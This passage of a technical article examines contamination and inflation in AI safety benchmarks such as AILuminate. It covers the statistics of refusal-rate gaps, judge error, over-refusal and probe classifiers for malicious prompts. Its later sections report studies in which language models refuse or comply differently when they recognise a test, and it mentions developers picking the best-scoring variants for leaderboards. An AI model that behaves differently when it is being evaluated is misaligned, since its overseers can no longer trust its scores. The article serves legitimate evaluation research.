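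The split keeps the official prompts hidden, but practice prompts can still come from the same source. Toloka, one of the suppliers, describes in *Standardizing AI safety with MLCommons* how it produced 12,000 English prompts in six weeks. Experts wrote 200 examples. Toloka then built a grid of 375 subcategories, types of user, scenarios and ways of framing a request, used a language model to generate prompts to fill it, and had experts reject or improve the weak ones. (MLCommons calls AILuminate's prompts "human-authored", which is hard to reconcile with that account.) A practice prompt and an official prompt can therefore come from the same cell of the grid, the same examples and the same language model.

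A little algebra shows what a comparison of the two sets would measure. Let $q$ be the model's refusal rate on equally hard prompts from an unrelated source, $a$ the advantage it gains from having trained on prompts with the same ancestry, and $m$ the further advantage from having seen the exact prompts. For a model trained on the practice set,

$$S_{\text{practice}} = q + a + m, \qquad S_{\text{official}} = q + a, \qquad S_{\text{practice}} - S_{\text{official}} = m$$

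The advantage from shared ancestry, $a$, cancels out of the difference between the two scores. A large difference would show that the model had memorised practice prompts, but a difference of zero would be consistent with any amount of inflation from shared sources. Measuring $a$ requires a third set of prompts, written by different authors.

MLCommons expects the offline practice test to have broadly the same statistical performance as the official one, but there seems to be no published comparison of the two. Ghosh and colleagues left all results out of their report because MLCommons may revise the results. They also say that the 1,200 openly published prompts came from the practice set, whereas MLCommons' *Technical Users* page describes them as a random 10% sample of the official test, which would mean that a tenth of the hidden test is public.

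How independent the official test is depends on the developer. It could serve as a held-out-source test for a model whose developer never used the practice prompts, provided that the prompt suppliers did not draw on one of the model's tuning sources. Other developers will have used the practice prompts, since MLCommons offers the practice test for improving models before an official run. The licence forbids training on the sample prompts, but Ghosh and colleagues record that MLCommons had not adopted signed agreements in which developers promise not to. A developer who revises a model until it does well on the practice test has used the practice set to guide tuning, even without training on its prompts, so the official test becomes a held-out-item test for that model.

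AILuminate also lacks harmless counterparts to its prompts. The prompts all represent malicious or vulnerable users, so a program that refused every one would earn the top grade, Excellent, which allows rule-breaking answers to at most 0.1% of prompts. MLCommons tries to prevent this with a rule against tuning models to selectively refuse whole topics.

### How a held-out set expires

A held-out set stops being held out when its prompts, or information about them, reach the people or the data that shape a model. The simplest way this happens is through publication, because developers gather ever more public text for training and other teams reuse the prompts as seeds. *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, by Truong, Wang and colleagues, cites a well-known example from coding in which GPT-4 solved ten out of ten older problems from the contest site Codeforces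 and none of ten recent ones.

Reusing published safety prompts may sometimes lower a model's safety score rather than raise it. For *Published safety prompts may create evaluation blind spots*, researchers at the Aithos Foundation wrote 200 rewordings of a published scenario that tempts a model into insider trading, and ran each prompt 100 times per model. A Llama 3 model went along with the trade in more than 85% of runs on the original wording and in about 1% on shorter versions. The researchers suggest that the published text was in the training data and that the model learned the bad behaviour along with the scenario. But rewordings of about the same length as the original also raised the failure rate, so length may explain part of the effect. Whatever the cause, the model's score on the published prompt was a poor guide to its behaviour on the rewordings.

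Scores on a secret prompt set also become less reliable when a team reuses the set to make decisions. Suppose a team has ten versions of a model that would each refuse 80% of harmful prompts in the long run, tests them all on the same 200 held-out prompts, and keeps the best. Each measured rate has a standard error of 2.8 points, so if the errors were independent, the winner would score about 84% on average by luck alone. Because the versions answer the same prompts, their errors are partly shared and the bias is smaller, but each further round of selection adds to it. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites a case in which one developer tried 27 private variants on a public leaderboard and then published the top scorer. *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* (2026) reports that in a 2025 contest for AI agents, some fixes for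 errors that were common in the public scenarios brought near-perfect public scores but worsened performance on the hidden scenarios.

The last way test prompts can leak is through logging. Testing a closed model means sending every prompt to the provider's servers in readable form. The provider may keep the prompts, and they may later end up in training data even if nobody intends this. Truong and colleagues contrast this with the SAT, the American college entrance exam, where candidates remember only some of the questions. Testers can avoid the problem with an open-weight model by downloading it and running it on private machines. For closed models, they have mostly relied on contracts in which the provider agrees not to log the prompts.

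Testers can still use a leaked prompt set on models whose training ended before the leak, provided they record when each prompt first leaked. Prompts that leaked in March, for example, cannot have affected a model whose training ended in January.

### MLCommons' refresh rules

In April 2026, MLCommons published rules, called the Continuous Prompt Stewardship System, for replacing AILuminate's prompts before they stop being useful. It said it would build the first parts of the system during the year. MLCommons will replace prompts based on their performance, not on a fixed schedule. The warning signs are that a prompt no longer separates safer models from less safe ones, that nearly every model passes it, or that its results have become correlated with other prompts' results.

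MLCommons bases these measures on item response theory, which the makers of school and medical exams use to analyse questions. In a common version of the theory, the chance that a model with overall safety $\theta$ passes a given prompt is

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-k(\theta - b)}}$$

where $b$ is the prompt's difficulty and $k$ is how sharply it separates models above that difficulty from models below it. A prompt with $k$ near zero tells the tester almost nothing. A low $k$ does not reveal whether the prompt has leaked or was simply a poor question, and a prompt that every model passes may be a sign of real progress. Replacing such prompts also tends to make the test harder over time, so a model's scores from different years will not be directly comparable.

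MLCommons will also take prompts from its own staff, volunteers from member organisations, vetted members of the public and hired specialists, in addition to its contracted suppliers. It will record who wrote each prompt, when, by what method and why. These two changes do more to address shared ancestry than the rotation does, because reserve prompts from the old suppliers still come from the same sources. New authors may be new sources, and the records would let testers check. Accepting prompts from the public carries a risk, since a volunteer can easily reword something from an existing dataset.

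MLCommons arranges with providers to let its test prompts through, because thousands of harmful requests would otherwise trigger their abuse detection. But providers can then tell which traffic is the test.

AILuminate scored 75 out of 100 for longevity under BenchRisk, against a median of 5 for the 26 benchmarks assessed. MLCommons calls BenchRisk independent, but that overstates it, because BenchRisk's numbered list of failures matches a questionnaire that AILuminate's makers had already answered about their own benchmark. They describe that questionnaire as the early version of a general one. *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* acknowledges that too few benchmarks score well on longevity to check whether a high score predicts a longer useful life.

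### The double-blind pilot

Contracts against logging still require the tester to trust the provider. On 27 August 2026, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced a test designed to hide the prompts from Google and the model from the testers. The test used Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small Google DeepMind model from an earlier generation. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit, tested it on AILuminate reserve prompts that no model had ever processed, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute tested it on private prompts about harmful content in a Singaporean context. OpenMined, which makes the software that coordinated the work, describes that software in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*.

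The test ran inside a secure enclave, a processor that encrypts everything in its memory and can issue a signed fingerprint of the software it is running. In the procedure Trask and colleagues describe, each side checks the fingerprint against the software it expects. One side then uploads the model and the other uploads the prompts. Each side reviews the code the other wants to run, with secret parts blacked out. The enclave runs nothing until both approve, then releases the results to whichever side they agreed on. In the pilot, AVERI held the keys to the AILuminate prompts and answers, and its staff judged the answers.

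The arrangement reduces the trust that testers must place in Google but does not remove it. Gemini relies on proprietary code that the team could not replace in time, so AVERI accepted the setup without being able to inspect all of the code. Google's own services sign and verify the fingerprint. The enclave's protection also assumes that the cloud provider and the chip maker will not collude against the user, and in this pilot Google was both the cloud provider and the model's owner. The setup still protects the prompts far better than sending them through an ordinary API.

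Trask and colleagues published no safety scores, so their pilot gives no estimate of inflation. Even with scores, keeping the reserve prompts secret would only prevent models from being exposed to them before the test. Reserve prompts from the same suppliers would still resemble the practice prompts used to tune a model. Singapore's prompts seem more likely to come from a separate source, although Trask and colleagues do not say who wrote them.

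## Calculating the gap and finding its cause

A tester who has a familiar set and a held-out set can calculate the gap between their scores and the gap's margin of error, which is often large. The tester can then work out how much of the gap is inflation.

### Two formulas

For any score $S$, such as the refusal rate, the gap is

$$G = S(\text{familiar}) - S(\text{held-out source})$$

Song and colleagues define a similar quantity for benchmarks in general as the benchmark score minus the score on an idealised set of questions with as little contamination as possible. Nobody can collect that set, so a held-out source is the practical substitute.

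To separate inflation from difficulty, the tester subtracts the gap of a reference model, one that did not train on the tuning source:

$$\hat{I} = G(\text{model}) - G(\text{reference model})$$

This formula assumes that the new prompts are harder than the familiar ones by the same amount for both models. To see what happens when they are not, let $d$ be the points a model loses because the new prompts are harder, and $a$ the points it gains on familiar prompts from shared ancestry. Each model's gap is $d + a$, so

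$$\hat{I} = a_{\text{model}} + (d_{\text{model}} - d_{\text{reference}}) - a_{\text{reference}}$$

The tester wants to estimate $a_{\text{model}}$. If the reference model handles subtle requests better, the bracket is positive and the estimate is too high. If the reference model was trained on an undisclosed source related to the tuning source, it has an advantage of its own and the estimate is too low.

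### An invented example

Suppose a model refuses 98% of 500 familiar prompts and 86% of 300 new ones, and a reference model given the same prompts refuses 90% of the familiar ones and 84% of the new ones.

| | Familiar (500) | New (300) | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 98% | 86% | 12 points | 7.9 to 16.1 |
| Reference model | 90% | 84% | 6 points | 1.1 to 10.9 |
| Estimated inflation | | | 6 points | −0.4 to 12.4 |

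The intervals use the standard formulas that Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends for language-model tests. Miller treats the test prompts as a random draw from a much larger imaginary pool, and the score on the whole pool is what the tester wants to know. A refusal rate $p$ on $n$ prompts has a standard error of

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

which is 0.6 points for the familiar set and 2.0 points for the new one. For a difference between independent samples, the squared standard errors add up. The gap therefore has a standard error of 2.1 points, and its 95% interval extends 1.96 times that, or 4.1 points, to each side. The inflation estimate combines four scores, so its margin is larger, at 6.4 points.

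The interval for the gap lies well above zero, which is enough to establish that the gap exists. The interval for the inflation includes both zero and the full 12-point gap, so we can't conclude that there is any inflation. This is partly due to sample size. If the true inflation were 6 points, a study this size would have only about a 45% chance of producing an interval that excludes zero.

The calculation treats the four scores as independent samples, but both models answered the same prompts. If the models tend to fail on the same prompts, much of the random variation from the choice of prompts affects both scores equally and cancels out of the comparison. Miller therefore recommends computing the difference between the models prompt by prompt. Suppose the reference model also fails to refuse 8 of the 10 familiar prompts and 30 of the 42 new prompts that the model did not refuse. The interval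 for inflation then narrows to between 1.6 and 10.4 points, which excludes zero. The percentages are the same as before, so readers can't calculate this narrower interval if a tester publishes only percentages.

### Scores near the ceiling

When a model's refusal rate drops from 98% to 86%, its failure rate rises from 2% to 14%. Out of 1,000 harmful requests, it would fail to refuse 140 instead of 20, seven times as many. A gap in percentage points obscures this kind of increase when scores are near 100%, so testers should report failure rates beside it.

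The ceiling also makes "equally harder" ambiguous. In the invented example, the reference model's failure rate goes from 10% on familiar prompts to 16% on new ones. If the new prompts add 6 points to any model's failure rate, the model's 2% would become 8% without any inflation, and the remaining 6 points are inflation. If they instead multiply any model's failure rate by 1.6, the model's 2% would become 3.2%, and 10.8 points are inflation.

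The second reading also changes the statistical conclusion. The model's failure rate rises sevenfold and the reference model's rises 1.6-fold, so the model's increase is about 4.4 times as large, with a 95% interval from 2.0 to 9.4. This interval lies entirely above 1, which indicates inflation, whereas the interval in percentage points included zero. Neither reading is clearly right, and a finding that appears on only one scale is not yet established. The tester should choose the scale before seeing the results, or report both.

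The simple standard error also breaks down when a model gets a perfect score. If a model refuses all 100 prompts, the formula gives a standard error of zero, as if the model could never fail. The Wilson interval, an older method that handles extreme rates better, puts the failure rate between 0 and 3.7%. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) presents a free software library of the same name for comparing language models, and the library includes the Wilson interval.

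### How near-duplicates shrink the sample

All of these formulas count each prompt as a separate piece of evidence. But two prompts that ask for the same thing in nearly the same words are not separate evidence, because a model that refuses one will usually refuse the other.

AdvBench is an extreme case. *Intent Laundering* (Golchin and Wetter, 2026) used an embedding model to measure the similarity of every pair of AdvBench's 520 prompts. Over 45% of the prompts were near-identical to another at a similarity threshold of 0.95, and over 11% at 0.99. At 0.85, only about 11% had no close match, compared with nearly 94% of an equally large sample from GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Keeping one prompt from each group of duplicates at a threshold of 0.9 left 207 AdvBench prompts, while all 200 standard HarmBench prompts remained.

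A common approximation for the effective sample size is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

where $m$ is the average number of prompts in a group and $\rho$ is the correlation between a model's results within a group, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (always the same). For AdvBench, $m$ is 520/207, or about 2.5. If the model treats near-duplicates exactly alike, the 520 prompts are worth 207, and if $\rho$ is 0.5, they are worth about 296. The margin of error on a 98% refusal rate is 1.2 points with 520 independent prompts and 1.9 with 207. The formula assumes groups of equal size, and AdvBench's are uneven (it has 24 bomb-making prompts), so the real loss is probably larger.

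Repetition widens the margin of error on the gap most when it is in the set with the lower score. In the invented example, if the 500 familiar prompts were as repetitive as AdvBench and the model treated near-duplicates alike, the margin would grow only from 4.1 to 4.4 points. But if the 300 new prompts were three variants each of 100 seeds, and the model treated the variants alike, the margin would be 6.9 points. This can happen when a language model generates prompts by varying a few human-written examples.

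Testers can handle repetition without deleting prompts. Miller's method adds up the deviations from the average within each group before squaring them:

$$\text{SE}_{\text{clustered}} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_{c} D_c^2}, \qquad D_c = \sum_{i \in c}(s_i - \bar{s})$$

Here $s_i$ is 1 if the model refused prompt $i$ and 0 if not, $\bar{s}$ is the overall refusal rate, and $D_c$ is the total deviation of group $c$. If the model tends to give the same result throughout a group, the deviations add up instead of cancelling out, and the standard error grows. On MGSM, which contains the same maths questions in many languages, the adjustment raised the standard error for an Anthropic model from 0.86 to 1.62 points. On a reading test with many questions about each passage, it tripled the standard error.

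A tester can also resample the data many times, drawing whole groups instead of single prompts, and see how much the score varies. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) does this because it uses several paraphrases of each question. It cites a 2026 finding by Messing that standard errors from typical pipelines are 40 to 60% too small.

Repeated answers to one prompt also form a group. Sampling 300 prompts ten times each gives 3,000 answers but still only 300 prompts. The repeats remove some of the randomness in the model's answers. In Miller's example, where prompt difficulty is spread evenly, two answers per prompt cut the variance of the score by a third, and no number of repeats could cut it by more than two thirds.

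### How many prompts a test needs

If every set has the same number of prompts, the number needed for a margin of error $w$ is

$$n = \frac{1.96^2}{w^2}\sum_{j} p_j(1-p_j)$$

where the sum runs over the two scores that make up a gap, or the four that make up an inflation estimate. The rates in the invented example give these sizes:

| Margin of error | Prompts in each set, for the gap | Prompts in each set, for the inflation |
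|---|---|---|
| ±5 points | 216 | 560 |
| ±4 points | 337 | 875 |
| ±3 points | 598 | 1,556 |
| ±2 points | 1,345 | 3,500 |

These are numbers of distinct prompts, so a repetitive set needs more prompts in total. The inflation column is calculated as if the two models' results were independent, and comparing the models prompt by prompt would usually take fewer.

The margin also needs to be well below the effect the tester wants to detect. If the margin equals the true effect, the interval will exclude zero only about half the time. For an 80% chance of detecting an effect of a given size, the tester puts that size in place of $w$ and replaces 1.96 with 2.80. Detecting 6 points of inflation in the invented example would then take about 800 prompts in each set. Chandrahas's library includes this calculation.

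The split between the two sets also affects precision. Scores near 100% vary little from sample to sample, so adding familiar prompts helps little. With 300 familiar and 500 new prompts instead of the reverse, the example's margin on the gap would fall from 4.1 to 3.4 points, and the interval for inflation would run from 0.2 to 11.8, which barely excludes zero. However, new prompts are more expensive.

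To show that a score is *not* inflated, a tester needs more than an interval that includes zero, because the test may simply have been too small. The usual solution is to decide in advance how much inflation would be negligible, then check whether the whole interval falls within that limit. The choice of limit can decide the result. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (Alderete, Betageri and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways to fine-tune a small safety classifier and reports a difference of 2.06 points, with a 90% interval from 1.17 to 2.95. The two methods would count as equivalent with a limit of 3 points and as different with a limit of 1. With the limit of 2 that the researchers had fixed before any run, the result was inconclusive.

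Testers who compare many models or sources must also allow for the number of comparisons. Twenty independent comparisons, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, have a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. Chandrahas reanalysed nine models' published scores on MMLU, a knowledge test with 14,042 questions, and corrected for all 36 pairings. Three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not statistically significant.

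### Harder prompts, doubtful labels and a different mix

After establishing a gap, the tester needs to rule out causes other than shared ancestry. The most obvious is that the new set is harder. Golchin and Wetter found that refusals depend heavily on overt wording, so a new set with subtler wording will probably lower most models' scores, whatever they trained on. The tester can check for this by running one or more reference models on both sets. The tester can also sort both sets by how openly the prompts state their aim and compare scores within each level.

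The check works poorly if the reference model is poor. Alderete and colleagues trained small classifiers, with 400 million parameters each, on about 29,000 prompts from the Aegis 2.0 collection. They compared these with Ministral 3 8B, a general chat model that they only prompted to label each text safe or unsafe. They scored both by balanced accuracy, which averages the share of unsafe prompts caught and the share of safe prompts passed.

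| | Aegis 2.0 test set | WildJailbreak | ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best small classifier on Aegis 2.0 | 84.6% | 69.6% | 82.4% |
| Ministral 3 8B, prompted | 76.8% | 77.7% | 80.2% |

With WildJailbreak as the held-out source, the classifier's gap is 15.0 points and Ministral's is −0.9, so the formula gives 15.9 points of inflation. With ToxicChat, it gives 5.6. But Ministral is about twenty times larger and may be better at reading disguised requests regardless of its training. If so, the bracket in the algebra above is positive and 15.9 is too high. A better reference would be another 400-million-parameter classifier trained on an unrelated collection.

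Doubtful labels can also create a gap. Suppose reviewers recheck the 300 new prompts in the invented example and decide that 20 of the 42 the model did not refuse are harmless. Without those 20, the refusal rate is 92%, and the gap falls from 12 points to 6. Reviewers also need to check the refused prompts, because checking the apparent failures alone can only raise the model's score. The familiar set needs relabelling too. Alderete and colleagues found that 219 of the 1,964 prompts in the Aegis 2.0 test set also appeared in its training set, and that 34 of those (16%) had different labels in the two places.

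The mix of toxic and safe prompts is a third possible cause. In ToxicChat, 7.3% of the prompts are toxic, so a classifier that labels everything safe has an accuracy of 92.7%. On a set that is half toxic, the same classifier would score 50%, and the difference would look like a gap. Balanced accuracy avoids this problem because the classifier scores 50% on both sets.

A refusal rate on harmful prompts alone is free of that problem, but it still depends on the mix of harm categories. Suppose a model refuses 99% of weapons requests and 80% of harassment requests, whatever their source. If weapons requests make up 90% of the familiar set and half of the new one, the model scores 97.1% and 89.5%. That is a gap of 7.6 points, even though the model treats the two sources identically. The check is to recompute both scores with the same category weights:

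$$S_{\text{adj}} = \sum_k w_k S_k$$

where $S_k$ is the refusal rate in category $k$ and $w_k$ is that category's share in a fixed mix. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, use this adjustment to compare refusals of prompts about different demographic groups, since some groups appear more often in toxic prompts. It moved the rates by as much as 2.2 points for one model. Published scores for guard models need the same correction, because their test sets differ widely in the share of harmful prompts.

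### Over-refusal

Over-refusal can hide a gap, as with the program that refuses everything. It can also create one if the model refuses anything written in the style of the familiar prompts, harmful or not. Testing the model on harmless prompts from both sources reveals either problem.

Suppose the model in the invented example refuses 40% of the harmless counterparts to the familiar prompts and 5% of the harmless counterparts to the new ones. It then refuses harmful prompts more often than harmless ones by 58 points for the familiar source and 81 points for the new one. The model therefore distinguishes harmful from harmless prompts better in the new source, even though its refusal score there is lower. Its high score on the familiar source partly reflects a tendency to refuse that style of request, harmful or not. If the reference model lacks this tendency, the tuning source is the likely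 cause.

Testers need to measure over-refusal directly because they cannot infer it from results on harmful prompts. Across the 21 open models that Al Hasan and Biswas tested, the rate of refusing harmless prompts had almost no correlation (−0.03) with the rate of giving unsafe answers to harmful ones. One model, Airavata, refused 41% of the harmless prompts in OR-Bench, a set of requests that only look dangerous, and still gave unsafe answers to 12% of the toxic ones. Alderete and colleagues saw a similar contrast on OR-Bench, where their trained classifiers flagged 27% to 66% of the harmless prompts as unsafe, while the prompted Ministral flagged 2% to 3%.

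### Judges and templates

A gap can also come from the judge. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) used eight common judges to score the same 1,040 answers, which Llama 2 and Llama 3 gave to AdvBench prompts with an attack string added. The harmful-response rates for a single model ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%. When one of the researchers labelled every answer by hand, the two models' rates were almost the same, at 4.2% for Llama 2 and 5.0% for Llama 3. The HarmBench classifier gave 4.4% and 1.9%, while OpenAI's moderation tool gave 3.5% and 7.7%, so Llama 3 looks safer with the first judge and Llama 2 looks safer with the second.

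These errors clustered by topic, so they could bias a comparison between sources. The HarmBench classifier missed 16 of the 26 harmful answers that the human found from Llama 3, and 14 of those 16 were about misinformation, such as fake news. The moderation tool wrongly flagged 34 of Llama 3's answers, 32 of which were apparently refusals, mostly of requests about bombs or weapons. If the familiar set contains many bomb prompts and the new set many requests for fake news, either judge could shrink the measured gap, the classifier by missing harmful answers to the new prompts and the moderation tool by flagging refusals of the familiar ones.

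The check is to have people label a sample of answers from each set and measure the judge separately on each. If a judge flags a share $r$ of the answers, catches a share $h$ of the truly harmful ones and wrongly flags a share $f$ of the rest, the true harmful-response rate is approximately

$$\frac{r - f}{h - f}$$

For example, suppose 10% of the answers in both sets are harmful, and the judge never flags a harmless answer but catches 90% of the harmful ones in the familiar set and 60% in the new set. The measured harmful rates are then 9% and 6%, and the formula corrects both to 10%. The reference model's answers also need their own sample, because *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found that judges validated on one model's answers do worse on another's.

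Replacing one judge with another is not enough, since judges often disagree. In *Do Encoders Suffice?* (2026), seven safety judges labelled the same answers, and their agreement was about 0.23 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. In *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026), one judge, PolyGuard, flagged 69% of the safe answers in a Chinese-language test as unsafe.

Refusals seem easier to judge than harm. Al Hasan and Biswas had two language models judge every answer. Across the 21 models tested, the over-refusal rates from the two judges had a correlation of 0.99, but the harmful-compliance rates had a correlation of only 0.36. Llama 3.1 8B's harmful-compliance rate was 0.11% with one judge and 1.12% with the other. Changing the judge is therefore likely to affect a gap in refusal rates less than a gap in harmful-response rates.

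Some judges give a score instead of a yes or no, so both sets need the same cutoff. Using a judge that rates answers from 1 to 5, Wan and colleagues found a harmful-response rate of 4.6% when a 3 counted as harmful and 1.3% when only a 5 did.

The text around a prompt can also affect safety scores. Nayan, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, gave 35 open models the same 200 HarmBench prompts in several framings. Presenting the request as hypothetical raised Qwen2 7B's compliance by 30 points. Framing had a significant effect in 21 of 140 combinations of model and framing when a language model judged the answers, but in only one when a keyword list was used.

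To rule out the template as the cause, the tester should send both sets through the same template, then through a second one, and check whether the gap stays the same. Sending identical prompts twice gives a baseline for noise. When Nayan and colleagues did this with harmless prompts, the rates differed by 0.14 points on average and 0.83 at most. Small formatting changes sometimes matter. In Alderete and colleagues' experiments, eight changes to spaces and quotation marks barely changed the difference between two training methods, but putting the text in capitals widened it by 4 points for one type of classifier and reversed it for another.

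### Models that recognise a test

A model may refuse more often when a prompt looks like a test. This would produce a gap if the familiar prompts look more like tests than the new ones do.

*Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of OLMo 3*, a 2026 analysis of a fully open model, counted how often the model's written reasoning mentioned a possible test. It did so much more often for bare harmful requests, such as those in AdvBench, than for the realistic, detailed prompts in the FORTRESS benchmark. Matching the format of the two sets should therefore remove some of this difference.

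The same analysis cites a study by Goodfire, an AI company, and the UK AI Security Institute, in which 3 to 6% of answers mentioned an evaluation. Those answers refused harmful requests 3 to 18 percentage points more often than the rest. Even at the upper end of both ranges, this difference could add only about one point to a model's overall refusal rate (6% of 18). But the share of such answers varies widely. *Do LLMs Comply Differently During Tests?*, a post about the 2025 study *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models*, reports signs of test awareness in up to 28% of ordinary HarmBench runs. If the 18-point difference applied there too, the effect would be about 5 points, enough to explain much of a typical gap.

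The direction of the effect also varies. According to *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models*, models that detect a test may comply more readily if the request seems to have no real consequences. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* found that Qwen3 32B's compliance rate was 24 to 46 points higher when it took a prompt for a test of its abilities than when it took the prompt for a safety test.

One check is to sample each prompt several times and compare, within the same prompt, the answers that mention a test with those that do not. Comparing across prompts would be misleading, because the prompts that make a model suspect a test are often ones any model would refuse. The OLMo analysis made the within-prompt comparison on FORTRESS at many stages of training, and the effect on refusals varied widely between stages.

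This check works only if the tester can read the model's reasoning, and it misses suspicion that the model does not write down. Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*, found the 5,000 neurons in the open model QwQ-32B whose activity differed most when its reasoning mentioned a test. Holding those neurons at their usual level nearly eliminated mentions of a test, but it also made the model refuse less, even in answers that would not have mentioned one. The loss of those mentions explained only 4 to 10% of the drop in refusals. About half of the drop occurred because the same neurons also push the model directly towards refusing. Experiments that suppress test awareness and then count refusals may therefore overstate how much that awareness affects refusals.

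Telling a model that it is being tested and checking whether its refusals change also gives results that are hard to interpret. Average compliance fell by 4.8 points when Nayan and colleagues added a sentence telling the models that a grader would assess the answer, and by 5.8 points when they added one telling them that the situation was real. Since these opposite messages had nearly the same effect, the models may become more careful when a prompt mentions stakes of any kind.

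A reference model removes this cause only if it recognises tests about as often as the model being tested. Even closely related models can differ in this. OLMo 3.1 has the same training data as OLMo 3 and differs only in having about three more weeks of reinforcement learning, but it mentions tests roughly twice as often.

### Four designs, from strongest to weakest

These checks can be combined, but the basic design of the study limits what it can show about cause.

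1. *Retraining without the source.* The tester trains two copies of a model that are identical except that one has the tuning source and the other has the same amount of safety data from elsewhere. The second copy then serves as the reference model in the inflation formula. Its starting point, size and other training are the same, so the new prompts should be about equally harder for both copies. The tester must also remove every relative of the source, or the second copy will keep some of the advantage. Training has its own randomness, so each version needs several runs. In Alderete and colleagues' experiments, repeated runs of the same setup had a standard deviation of between 0.4 and 2.0 points. They cite simulations in which a comparison with one run on each side missed three out of four real improvements. This design is usually open only to developers and to researchers who train their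 own models.

2. *A reference model.* This is the best design available for a finished model. It removes any difficulty that affects both models equally, along with errors in the labels and the judge that affect both equally. It depends on a good choice of reference, ideally one of similar size and general training that has no link to the source. Using several reference models shows how much the estimate depends on the choice. If the inflation is 6 points with one and 14 with another, the data do not support a single figure.

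3. *Matched prompts.* Building the new set to the specification in the previous section removes the differences that the tester thought to match. It cannot remove the others, such as a plausible backstory that makes a request harder to recognise as harmful. Adding a reference model to a matched set costs little and covers part of what matching misses.

4. *A bare comparison.* The tester runs the model on two existing datasets and subtracts. The result shows that the score on familiar prompts does not carry over to that other set, which may be all that a buyer of the model needs to know. It says almost nothing about the cause, because the two sets may also differ in difficulty, labels, mix and format. Even a precise gap from this design describes one held-out source, and another source may give a different one.

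## Classifiers trained with whole datasets left out

Retraining without a tuning source is the strongest way to measure inflation, but it takes a lot of compute for a chat model. It is easier with a probe, a simple classifier that reads a language model's activations and trains in minutes. A researcher can remove a dataset, retrain the probe and see how much its performance drops. Fomin did this with one dataset after another and found that ordinary tests overstated the classifiers' performance by 8.0 to 16.5 points.

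### Leaving out one dataset at a time

Fomin, who works at the security company Zenity, collected 18 public datasets with about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. Some of the malicious prompts are plain harmful requests from AdvBench and HarmBench. Others are jailbreaks, prompt injections (instructions hidden in an email or document that an AI agent has to process), or attempts to get a secret password out of a chatbot. The harmless prompts include general questions and emails from the energy company Enron.

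Fomin ran every prompt through Meta's Llama-3.1-8B and saved the 4,096 activations from its last layer at the end of the user's message. The classifier is a logistic regression on those activations. It multiplies each one by a learned weight, adds the results and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1, where a high score means "malicious".

The usual test for such a classifier is five-fold cross-validation. The researcher shuffles all the prompts together, splits them into five parts, and tests on each part after training on the other four. Every dataset contributes to the training each time, so this is a held-out-item test. Leave-one-dataset-out testing splits by dataset instead. For each dataset $D_i$, the researcher trains a classifier $f_{-i}$ on all the other datasets and uses it to score the prompts in $D_i$.

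Both tests use the same prompts and labels. An Enron email gets one score from a classifier trained on other Enron emails and another from a classifier that never saw any. The second classifier serves as the reference model in the inflation formula. Because the two classifiers also share a design and the rest of their training data, harder prompts and doubtful labels cannot explain the difference between the scores.

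A shortage of training data can't explain the gap either. Cross-validation trains on about 84,000 prompts, four fifths of the total, and about 90,000 remain even when the largest dataset is left out. But removing a dataset can also remove the only examples of a type of attack, such as attempts to extract a password. The classifier then loses useful information about that attack as well as the dataset's surface cues, and the gap includes both losses.

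### What AUC measures

Fomin's main score is the AUC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". Alderete and colleagues describe it as a matter of pairs. If a tester picks one unsafe and one safe prompt at random, the AUC is the chance that the unsafe one gets the higher score:

$$\text{AUC} = P\big(s(x_{\text{unsafe}}) > s(x_{\text{safe}})\big)$$

where $s$ is the classifier's score. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The measure needs no threshold, the cutoff above which a classifier flags a prompt, so a badly placed cutoff cannot distort it.

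With ordinary cross-validation, the classifier on Llama-3.1-8B had an AUC of 0.996. On the official test sets that six of the datasets provide, it had 0.997. With whole datasets left out, it had 0.912. Out of every 1,000 pairs of one malicious and one harmless prompt, the classifier puts about 4 in the wrong order on familiar data and about 88 on new data. The other language models that Fomin tried show the same pattern:

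| Model supplying the activations | AUC, cross-validation | AUC, dataset left out | Gap | Wrongly ordered pairs per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 | 8.0 points | 1, then 80 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 | 8.4 points | 4, then 88 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 | 15.4 points | 2, then 155 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 | 16.5 points | 2, then 171 |

Cross-validation barely distinguishes these four, though the weakest makes about twice as many ranking errors on new data as the strongest. The two small Qwen models have the largest gaps, but size does not keep helping. Llama-3.3-70B, almost nine times the size of Llama-3.1-8B, had an AUC of 0.910 with datasets left out. (Fomin did not run the matching cross-validation on it because of the cost.)

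A detector can have a high AUC and still catch few attacks under a strict limit on false alarms. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) found such cases when testing detectors on twelve families of jailbreak.

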